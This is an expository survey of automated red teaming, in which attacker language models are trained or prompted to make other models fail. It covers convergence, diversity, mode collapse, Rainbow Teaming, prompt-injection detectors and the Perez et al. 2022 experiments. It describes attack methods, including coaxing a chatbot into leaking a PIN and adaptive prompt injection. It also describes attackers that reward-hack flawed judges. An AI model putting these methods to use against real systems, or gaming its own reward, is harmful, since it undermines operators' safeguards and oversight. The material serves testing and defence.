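# Convergence and stability of automated red-teaming methods that generate adversarial prompts

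## What automated red teaming searches for, and what convergence and stability mean

Automated red teaming tests a language model by having a second language model write prompts meant to make the first one fail. The name comes from red teams, people who attack an organisation's systems at its request to find weaknesses it can repair. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that much later work builds on. One model generates test questions, the model under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Developers now do this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI used this model's attacks to harden GPT-5.6.

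Training an attacking model can go wrong without the success rate showing it. The model may keep repeating one prompt or exploit a flaw in the classifier. Asking whether a method converges therefore requires first defining what it searches for and which quantity should settle.

### The attacker, the defender and the judge

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a customer's PIN in its instructions and must never reveal it. The test uses three models. The attacker writes a prompt, either from scratch or by paraphrasing a seed prompt, which means rewording it while keeping its intent. The defender, here the bank's chatbot, replies. The judge scores the reply 1 if it reveals the PIN and 0 if it does not, and this score is the attacker's reward. Training makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring prompts, and the process repeats. The defender may stay frozen throughout, or it may train at the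 same time with the opposite reward.

A few lines of code can check whether a reply contains the right four-digit PIN, but most failures can't be detected so simply. Deciding whether a reply is offensive, or whether it amounts to usable criminal advice, takes a trained classifier or another language model, and these make mistakes.

People use language models to write prompts because there are too many possible strings to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-token prompts, nearly all of them meaningless. Human testers write sensible prompts, but relatively few of them. The hand-written dataset that Perez and colleagues used for comparison contained 2,598 opening questions. Their attacker, with a one-line instruction and no training, produced 500,000, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply.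 Wallace and colleagues point out that a defender trained on a small fixed set quickly overfits to its attack patterns and remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, add that an automated attacker can adapt to the weaknesses of a particular defender, which a static benchmark cannot do.

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) compares an automated attacker with human testers, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Sixteen people each spent five minutes trying to draw a toxic reply from a Llama 2 chat model. None of their 100 prompts produced a reply that the judge scored above 0.5, while a trained attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. However, the attacker had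 a whole training run to find them, and some of the 196 successes are doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a 94% probability of being toxic to a courteous reply telling the user that a career in medicine was unrealistic for a language model.

### One failure, the worst failure, many failures

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the defender's response, $D(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the defender gives that response, and $s(x,y)$ for the judge's score between 0 and 1. The reward of a prompt is the judge's expected score:

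$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

The reward $R(x)$ is an expectation because the defender samples its replies. If a prompt gets the defender to reveal the PIN one time in ten, its reward is 0.1. In practice, researchers estimate $R(x)$ from a few replies. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) averages five when evaluating an attack. The attacker is a probability distribution $\pi(x)$ over prompts.

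This notation separates three tasks that the phrase "finding failures" runs together. To show that the bank's chatbot is unsafe, a tester needs one prompt whose reward exceeds some threshold $\tau$. To know how bad things can get, the tester needs the prompt with the highest reward, $\arg\max_x R(x)$. To repair the chatbot, the tester wants the whole set

$$X_\tau = \{\,x : R(x) \ge \tau\,\}$$

or a sample that represents it well, because blocking one wording leaves the others open. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, define red teaming by this set. They see little reason to prefer an attack scored 0.96 to one scored 0.83, all the more so because a human reader might rank the two the other way round. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, likewise ask for many different effective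 attacks. Coverage is the share of the possible failures that the attacks found represent, and since $X_\tau$ is far too large to list, every measure of coverage needs some way of grouping prompts.

Researchers compute the attack success rate, the usual headline figure, in two ways. Kwon and colleagues take the share of 1,024 generated prompts that succeed, while Wallace and colleagues take the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Neither version measures coverage. Under the first definition, an attacker that writes the same reliable PIN prompt 1,024 times scores close to 100%.

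### Two basic measures of diversity

Because the success rate is blind to repetition, most studies report a measure of diversity beside it. SelfBLEU measures overlap in wording. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences of one sentence recur in a set of reference sentences, and uses the attacker's other outputs as the references. "What is the PIN for this card" and "What is the PIN for that card" share four of their six two-word sequences, so they overlap heavily. "Which four digits unlock my account" shares none with either, although it asks for the same thing. Hong and colleagues average the score over sequences of two to five words and over all prompts in the set $X$, then subtract it from 1 so that a higher value means more variety:

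$$\text{lexical diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{SelfBLEU}_X(x)$$

The other measure aims at meaning. A sentence-embedding model $\phi$ turns each prompt into a vector, in such a way that sentences of similar meaning point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity, and 1 minus the cosine is their distance. For $N$ prompts the average distance is

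$$\text{semantic diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_j)\rVert}$$

Here the three PIN questions would probably lie close together, as they should. Padmakumar and colleagues compute the average similarity separately for each attack goal, so that attacks don't count as diverse just because their goals differ. Hong and colleagues apply both measures only to prompts above the success threshold, which is sensible because random text is very diverse but useless.

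The average distance between prompts can still mislead. Fifty copies each of two prompts whose vectors are at right angles have an average distance of about 0.5, while a hundred different prompts with a similarity of 0.6 between every pair have an average distance of only 0.4. The attacker that repeats two prompts therefore gets the better diversity score. Neither measure shows whether the attacks use different strategies, and *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that an attacker can satisfy a diversity term by varying the wording of a few strategies.

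### How policy-gradient training works

Most trained attackers learn by a policy gradient. The policy is the attacker's distribution $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the model, and the aim is to raise the expected reward $V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)]$. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,\big]$$

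where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of a group of attacks. Only the attacker's own log-probabilities enter the derivative, so the method needs no access to the inside of the defender or the judge. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, for example, let the attacker write twelve attacks for each goal. If three of the twelve reveal the PIN, the average reward is 0.25. The three successes then carry a weight of +0.75 and the nine failures a weight of −0.25, and the update makes the former more probable and the latter less so. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Many methods subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the attacker's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the attacker before training,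 which helps to keep the prompts readable. Nothing in the formula depends on what the attacker has written before, so repeating a successful attack pays as well as discovering a new one.

### Three senses of convergence

Convergence of the reward means that $V(\theta)$ stops changing. It indicates only whether more training would raise the judge's score. This kind of convergence is the easiest to observe, and experimenters use it to decide when to stop training. Hong and colleagues set the length of training by when the first method had held an average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row. However, a high, steady reward reveals little about the attacks that produced it. Kwon and colleagues trained one attacker with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and another with their own method. About 92% of each attacker's prompts succeeded, but when the researchers grouped the successful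 prompts by meaning, they found 3 distinct attacks from the PPO attacker and 134 from the other.

Convergence of the attacker's distribution means that $\pi_\theta$ approaches some fixed distribution $\pi^*$, which determines which attacks the tester will get and how often. $\pi^*$ depends on the objective. If only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, an attacker that maximizes reward should never write the third. Any split between the first two is optimal, even one that leaves out the second, because the expected reward is always 0.9. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) aims to sample each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so it has a single target distribution of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Its expected reward is lower, at 0.825, because it still samples the third prompt.

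Kwon and colleagues prove that their training loss is zero exactly when the attacker samples from $\pi^*$, that is, in proportion to reward. The proof does not establish whether gradient steps on a real model, with noisy scores and a limited number of samples, will reach that distribution.

Convergence has a third sense when the defender trains too, because the attacker's reward function then changes during training. The natural end point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better against the other's current strategy by changing only its own. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the attacker and the defender. On harmful requests, the attacker's reward is the judge's score and the defender's is 1 minus that score. The defender also earns a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless requests,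 so that it does not learn to refuse everything.

A flat reward curve is poor evidence of equilibrium. Suppose the bank's chatbot can guard its PIN in English or in French but not in both. The attacker switches to the unguarded language, the defender follows, and the attacker switches back. The success rate averaged over many rounds may hold steady while both models keep switching. Equilibrium also doesn't imply safety. At equilibrium in this example, each side picks either language with equal probability, and half the attacks succeed.

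### Stability and how it fails

Training is stable if it improves steadily and repeatably across runs, without sudden loss of reward, validity or diversity. Training can converge without being stable, as when an attacker collapses to generating a single prompt. Its reward and distribution have both converged, but it has lost diversity.

That shrinking is called mode collapse, in which the attacker's output narrows to a few similar attacks although others would also succeed. Zhao and colleagues compared an attacker trained mainly on the judge's score with one that also earned reward for novelty. Their success rates were 88.5% and 86.8%, a gap too small to notice on a reward curve, but their SelfBLEU-based diversity scores were 0.037 and 0.570.

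An attacker can also earn reward from prompts that aren't attacks. Kwon and colleagues observed that a toxicity classifier may give meaningless strings a score of 0.2 to 0.3, a small reward that is easy to collect. When they removed every constraint on readability, both versions of the GFlowNet attacker they tested ended with no successful attacks. Earning reward through a flaw in the judge is called reward hacking. Judges can wrongly reward fluent text too. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to obtain a cake recipe. The reply reveals somebody's email address and phone number but contains no recipe, and the judge still counts it as a success. The equivalent in the PIN test would be a reply with four wrong digits. Liu and colleagues caution that an error by the judge does not by itself prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. Rescoring the attacks with a second judge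 that the attacker never trained on is a useful check. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the success rate fell sharply for the attacker trained mainly for the first judge's score.

The learning signal sometimes disappears. If all twelve attacks on the PIN fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight in the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the round. The same happens if all twelve succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues let such groups contribute no gradient, and Liu and colleagues drop groups whose rewards barely vary. The risk is greatest at the start, against a strong defender, and during joint training whenever one side gets far ahead, so Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before they begin training the defender. Graded scores help because a half-compliant reply earns more than a flat refusal, but a judge that gives partial credit may give some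 to gibberish.

Two runs of the same method may also produce different results. Kwon and colleagues ran an ordinary GFlowNet attacker three times against a defender that they had hardened with attacks from another method. Its mean success rate was 64%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, while their modified version averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but a single run of the ordinary attacker would have been a poor guide to its average performance. Diversity can also vary between runs when the success rate is steady. When Zhao and colleagues ran a novelty-seeking attacker three times, its success rate varied by about 1 percentage point, while one measure of lexical diversity had a mean of 0.53 and a spread of 0.15.

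## Search with an untrained paraphraser: repeated sampling and the Rainbow Teaming archive

The simplest attacker is a language model with frozen weights that rewords a seed prompt many times. Because the model isn't trained, its distribution never changes, and there is no training to collapse or become unstable. The open questions are how much we can learn about the defender from a given number of paraphrases, and how well a frozen model can do if it builds on its earlier successes.

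### Paraphrases as training data

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used GPT-3 to produce variations of attacks that people had written. The attacks targeted a classifier that had to reject a language model's proposed next sentence of a story if a character came to physical harm in it. Contractors wrote sentences describing such harm that the classifier wrongly accepted. GPT-3 then reworded each one, changing names and details, until the team had five to ten versions that the classifier also accepted.

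This method added 12,514 paraphrases to the training set, compared with 1,492 handwritten examples. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, against 46% of the handwritten examples. A reworded sentence can get past the classifier because the classifier misses the injury or because the rewording has removed it. Keeping only accepted versions selects for both, so counting every accepted paraphrase as a failure would have overstated the number of failures almost fivefold.

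The team then trained classifiers on sets of equal size, adding first the handwritten examples, then the paraphrases, then attacks that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word substitutions. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last one. The time rose at every stage, but the doubling is the combined effect of all three kinds of attack. On ordinary stories, the original classifier and the one trained with paraphrases each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, so the paraphrases made no visible difference there. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train an attacker by reinforcement learning but dropped the attempt, partly because the attacker's examples showed little variety.

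A more recent experiment better isolates the effect of paraphrases. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) study prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Their detector examines each sentence and deletes those it classifies as malicious. To harden it, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, producing up to 21 versions. They generated all of these in advance, without feedback from the detector. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the rewritten examples in the detector's training.

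The test used a much stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrote each injection over six rounds and received the result of every attempt. The table gives results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on two benchmarks of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Weight $\alpha$ | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
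|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

On AgentDojo, paraphrases written without access to the detector gave real protection against an attacker who adapted to it, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The last row for AgentDyn shows why attack success should not be read alone. The agent there completes only 3.3% of its tasks, and it is hard to misuse mainly because its detector deletes so much of what it needs to read. The AgentDyn figures are also noisy. When the researchers loosened the detector that had not been trained on paraphrases so that it deleted fewer sentences, the share of completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, when one would expect it to rise. Some of the drop between the first two rows may therefore be chance.

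### What repeated sampling guarantees

Both experiments used paraphrases to improve a defender. A tester who wants to know whether failures remain has to use elementary probability to work out what they can conclude from a given number of samples without failures.

Take the bank's chatbot again, and let $p$ be the probability that one paraphrase from the frozen model gets it to reveal the PIN. This counts the randomness in both the paraphrase and the reply. One attempt misses with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent attempts all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

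$$P(\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ samples}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

For a 95% chance of success, set $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ and solve for $N$:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. If one paraphrase in a thousand works, the tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A thousand samples would give only a 63% chance.

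If all $N$ samples come back clean, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, or roughly $3/N$, because any larger $p$ would produce $N$ clean samples less than 5% of the time. Three thousand clean samples bound $p$ at about one in a thousand, while 21, the number the seven-style procedure yields for one instruction, bound it only at about 13%.

The formula assumes independent samples and an accurate judge. Separate calls to a frozen model are independent, but ten versions requested in a single reply may not be, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. The formula also does not apply to an attacker that adapts its next query to the last reply; Wallace and colleagues compare repeated with sequential queries in their work on GPT-Red. If the judge misses half of all real failures, $N$ clean verdicts bound $p$ only at $6/N$. False alarms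 cause the opposite error, since the search may report a failure that is not real.

A more serious limit is that $p$ belongs to the paraphraser as much as to the defender. Write $q(x)$ for the probability that the frozen model writes prompt $x$. If the defender's replies are deterministic, $p$ is the total probability that $q$ gives to the set of failures:

$$p = \sum_{x \in X_\tau} q(x)$$

A prompt that the paraphraser never writes adds nothing to this sum, however badly the defender handles it. Suppose the chatbot protects its PIN in English but reveals it in French, and the paraphraser writes only in English. Then $p$ is zero. A million samples without a leak would correctly bound $p$ at three in a million, but the bank still wouldn't learn that the chatbot reveals the PIN in French.

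Repeated sampling cannot reach every prompt in practice, even when a language model samples from its full vocabulary and so gives every string a nonzero probability. If each of a prompt's twenty tokens has a probability of 1%, the whole prompt has a probability of $10^{-40}$, and no feasible number of samples will produce it. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens at each step, which makes the probability of some prompts exactly zero.

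Sampling ordinary stories missed most of the story classifier's weakness to deliberate attack and nearly all of its improvement after adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the original filtered system let an injury through about 3 times in 100,000 on ordinary stories, but contractors looking for failures found one every 13 minutes. After all the adversarial training, the classifier took twice as long to fool, while the estimated rate on ordinary stories was 2.2 in 100,000, too close to the earlier figure to tell apart.

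### Replacing the worst paraphrase with a learned perturbation

One way around a paraphraser's narrow range is to shift the model's internal representation of a prompt instead of rewording the prompt. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) does this with latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), which also trains the model to cope with the shift. The paper studies the quality of answers to ordinary requests, so the worst paraphrase in its experiments is the wording that gets the poorest answer.

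A language model represents a prompt as vectors, called hidden states, which it recomputes at each layer. Fu and Barez measured how far each paraphrase's hidden state lay from that of the original request, using 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The further away the worst paraphrase lay, the more the answer tended to worsen, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This correlation is modest, so distance alone would be a poor way to pick out bad wordings.

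LAP turns this observation into two nested loops. The inner loop freezes the model and adds a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at one layer. Let $J_0$ be the model's loss on the desired answer without the shift, and $J_\delta$ its loss with the shift; a low loss means that the model finds the desired answer likely. The inner loop looks for the largest shift that leaves the loss almost unchanged:

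$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is a proxy for preserved meaning, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. A penalty enforces the limit, and its weight grows whenever the loss rises too far. The outer loop then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to produce the desired answer despite it.

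The search can follow gradients, which it can't do through discrete words. It needs no collection of paraphrases and no judge during training, and it can move in directions that a paraphrasing model would rarely take. The finished model also runs as fast as before.

LAP doesn't guarantee that $\delta$ corresponds to a sentence. It has no step that maps the shifted vectors back to text, so it produces no prompt that a tester could inspect or report. A small change in loss also doesn't prove that the meaning stayed the same. A paraphrase that badly damaged the answer would raise the loss and break the constraint, so the inner loop finds a large shift that does limited damage rather than the worst paraphrase.

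The inner loop also does not appear to settle. Fu and Barez report that the size of $\delta$ kept growing throughout the inner loop, whether the limit was tight or loose, so the size of the shift depends partly on the number of steps. With the tightest limit, the penalty weight kept rising too. Under their update rule, the weight rises only while the loss exceeds the limit, which suggests that the constraint was often violated.

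For each request, the main test used the worst answer across all the wordings and measured how often a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred it to an answer from GPT-4. The table compares Fu and Barez's method with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on 10,000 additional paraphrased requests.

| Worst-case win rate | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
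| With added paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| LAP | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

Plain paraphrases come close to LAP on two of the three models, and LAP's clearest advantage was measured on only 40 requests. For Llama-3-8B, a separate experiment in the same paper gives a different worst-case rate for LAP, 4.98%. The gap between the two LAP figures is several times LAP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning.

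The prompt-injection detector provides better evidence that such shifts can help against real text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik also trained versions of it on perturbed embeddings that did not have to match any sentence. These versions resisted the adaptive attacker nearly as well as those trained on paraphrases, with a similar or slightly larger drop in completed tasks. The result is encouraging for defenders, but it rests on experiment, and a red team still cannot add a perturbed vector to its list of failures.

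### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

A search over real text can also cover a wider range of prompts by starting from ones that have already worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps every model frozen and stores the search's progress in an archive. It adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far in each of many categories.

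In the main experiments, the archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as slang or role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. To start the search, a language model writes prompts for the risk categories and adapts them to the styles.

Each iteration then draws a parent prompt at random from the archive and chooses a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompt scores poorly. The attacker, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the target's risk category and then to fit its style. A filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's, which happens to about 24% of candidates. The defender answers the prompts that remain.

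A second copy of the Llama 2 model acts as judge. It compares the new response with the one stored for the cell's current prompt and picks the more harmful one. It repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. If the new response wins most of the comparisons, its prompt replaces the old one. An attack on one topic can thus become what Samvelyan and colleagues call a stepping stone, the starting point for an attack on another topic.

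### What the archive would converge to

Samvelyan and colleagues do not prove convergence, but the replacement rule makes it possible to work out what would have to hold. Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of a prompt, for example its expected reward $R(x)$, and let $e_t$ be the prompt that a given cell holds after $t$ iterations. If the judge always picks the better prompt, a challenger $x'$ replaces $e_t$ only when $f(x') > f(e_t)$. Therefore

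$$f(e_{t+1}) = \max\{f(e_t),\, f(x')\} \ge f(e_t)$$

The quality of each cell never falls and can't exceed 1, so it must converge to some value. This convergence of the reward in each cell holds however bad the attacker is, and an attacker that only ever wrote one prompt would reach it immediately.

A guarantee of reaching the best possible prompt for a cell requires a stronger condition. Suppose that at every iteration, whatever the archive contains, the search proposes that prompt with probability at least $c > 0$. The probability that it has not proposed the prompt after $T$ iterations is then at most $(1-c)^T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. This is the sampling formula with $c$ in place of $p$, and it has the same weakness. If $c$ is $10^{-40}$, the bound stays close to 1 for any practical number of iterations, so the guarantee is useless.

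The archive can raise $c$ enormously, because a prompt that is almost impossible to write from scratch may be an easy rewrite of one already stored. But it can also put a successful prompt out of reach, because it keeps only winners and so discards intermediate steps that have no value of their own. Suppose the bank's chatbot reveals its PIN only in response to French verse, and the attacker writes French verse only when the parent is already in French. A plain French request gets a refusal, loses its comparison and never enters the archive, so the attacker never has a French parent to turn into verse.

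Some of the reported settings further limit which prompts the search can reach. The attacker can write at most 256 tokens and samples from a truncated set of likely tokens, so some rewrites have probability zero. The similarity filter blocks small edits, even when changing one word would make a nearly successful prompt succeed. The search might still reach the same prompt from another parent, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

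The first claim, that quality never falls, holds only if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a cell holds its best possible prompt and the judge wrongly prefers a weaker challenger in 1% of comparisons. Over 2,000 iterations with 16 candidates each (the smallest batch size that Samvelyan and colleagues report), that prompt would be compared with about 240 challengers on average after filtering. The probability that it wins every comparison would be $0.99^{240}$, or about 9%.

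The search may of course find a strong prompt again after losing one. To see where this leads, divide the candidates for a cell into strong and weak, let $g$ be the share that are strong, and let $\eta$ be the judge's error rate when it compares a strong prompt with a weak one. In the long run, gains and losses balance, and the share of time during which the cell holds a strong prompt is

$$\frac{g(1-\eta)}{g(1-\eta) + (1-g)\eta}$$

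If 10% of candidates are strong and the judge errs 5% of the time, the cell holds a strong prompt 68% of the time. If only 1% are strong, the figure drops to 16%. Judge errors therefore do the most harm when strong prompts are rare, which is also when a tester most needs a search. Majority voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge.

Even an exact judge of responses wouldn't fully restore the claim. The algorithm queries the defender once for each new prompt and stores that response. A prompt that reveals the PIN nine times in ten can be replaced by one that does so one time in ten, if the weaker prompt happens to draw an unusually harmful reply. The stored response is then more harmful, but the expected reward has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. The judge's comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No function $f$ then describes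 the judge's choices, and the cell may keep changing forever.

### What the experiments found

Samvelyan and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affected the search. In one variant, a new prompt replaced the old one whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated the response to the new prompt as more likely to be unsafe. This variant did better than the standard method when Llama Guard measured success but worse when GPT-4 did, a sign of reward hacking. It also nearly stopped updating the archive once its scores approached the maximum of 1. The standard method, which uses pairwise comparisons, kept replacing prompts, and the researchers interpreted this as continued improvement. Some replacements probably were improvements, but a judge choosing almost at random between two equally harmful responses would also keep replacing prompts.

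The headline results are for attacks on small models released in 2023 and 2024. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Three runs against the Llama 2 model gave a standard error of less than one percentage point, so the success rate, at least, was repeatable. The full method also beat a version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells, which supports the idea of stepping stones.

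A full grid can still lack variety, because the algorithm never checks that a prompt fits the cell the attacker wrote it for, and one effective prompt can spread across many cells with minor changes. The similarity filter reduces this repetition. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive's SelfBLEU, which measures overlapping wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter can't help with strategies outside the ten styles that the designers chose. Estimating how many strategies a search has missed is a separate problem, which *PIPETTE* addresses.

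Results also depended heavily on the judge. In a cybersecurity version of the experiment, an automated judge of the same type that guided the search counted every prompt as successful against all four defenders, while human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%. The gap between judges was wider when Samvelyan and colleagues aimed the method at 100 specific harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They generated 1,000 prompts and had the defender respond to each four times. Llama Guard counted 66 successes covering 41 of the requests, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 covering 7. By either count, a specific request was much harder to satisfy than a broad cell of the grid.

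In the last experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from twelve archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The training helped substantially, but the 0.3% rate applies only to prompts found by searching against the model before that training.

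## Reinforcement learning with a single reward: the 2022 attacker of Perez and colleagues

Rainbow Teaming improves its prompts without changing the attacker's weights. In 2022, Perez and colleagues instead trained the attacker, so that prompts like its successful ones became more likely. They used a reward based on the judge's score and a KL penalty to limit the loss of variety. The method is simple enough that we can write down the distribution it should approach and compare it with the actual results.

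### Four ways to write a question

The defender was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker started as the same model with a different instruction. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which people try to provoke a chatbot. The judge classified 84.5% of that dataset's utterances correctly. At this error rate, many of the failures it flags can be false alarms when real failures are rare, so the lowest success rates below deserve the most caution.

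Every attack was a question that could open a conversation. In the first method, zero-shot generation, the frozen attacker continued a list of questions. The second, stochastic few-shot generation, also kept the weights fixed but added five earlier questions to the instruction as examples. The probability of choosing a question as an example was proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the judge's score for the reply to that question and $T$ is a temperature, set to 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1.

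In the third method, supervised learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass over these questions, to avoid overfitting and preserve variety. In the fourth method, they trained this fine-tuned attacker further with reinforcement learning.

For the last step they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a form of the policy gradient described earlier. The model learns to predict the final reward as it writes, and this prediction serves as the baseline. The reward for a question with score $s$ was $-\ln(1-s)$, or −3 if it had no question mark. Raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. This strongly favored questions that made the judge nearly certain, although a tester who only wants failures has little use for the increase from 0.9 to 0.99.

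Perez and colleagues expected this reward to drive the attacker towards a single question, so they added a KL penalty for diverging from its starting distribution. The loss weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the A2C term by $1-\alpha$. They trained attackers with $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

### Success and variety at each penalty strength

The table compares the four methods with the human-written questions in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. SelfBLEU here is each question's highest overlap with any of 1,000 others, averaged over the questions. A lower value means more variety. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

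| Source of questions | Offensive replies | SelfBLEU | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 0.423 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 0.443 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 0.498 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 0.518 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 0.793 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 0.844 | 23.3% |
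| Human writers | 11.7% | 0.485 | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the trained attacker did about as well as the human writers, and its questions were nearly as varied, as measured by SelfBLEU. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but removed most of the variety. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" and typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

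The reinforcement learning attacker collapsed onto one theme, invisibility, though the wording of its questions still varied. Questions about invisibility were already among the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies, which formed the training data for the supervised attacker. Reinforcement learning made this known failure much more frequent.

Between $\alpha=0.35$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the share of offensive replies rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share of questions that were themselves offensive stayed at about 19%, so the attacker did not draw more offensive replies simply by asking offensive questions more often. Of the human-written questions, 36% were offensive.

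Some of the gain was available without training. An untrained attacker with 7 billion parameters, using few-shot examples chosen at a very low temperature, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, nearly matching the trained attacker at $\alpha=0.4$. Its wording was much more varied, with a SelfBLEU of 0.337, but 36% of its questions were offensive, compared with 13.5% of the trained attacker's. To find out what kinds of failure the chatbot had, Perez and colleagues grouped by meaning the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies, rather than the trained attacker's questions.

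The paper reports one result for each penalty weight and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. The trade-off between success and variety is large enough to be convincing, but the experiment doesn't show how reliably a given weight produces a given balance between the two.

### The optimum without a penalty

Mode collapse can look like a failure of training. For an attacker that only maximizes reward, though, it can be the correct solution. The expected reward is an average of the rewards of individual prompts, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

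$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)R(x) \le \max_x R(x)$$

The two sides are equal exactly when $\pi$ gives all its probability to prompts with the highest reward. If only one prompt has the highest reward, the only optimal policy is to write that prompt every time. If several prompts tie, any split among them is optimal, including always writing the same one.
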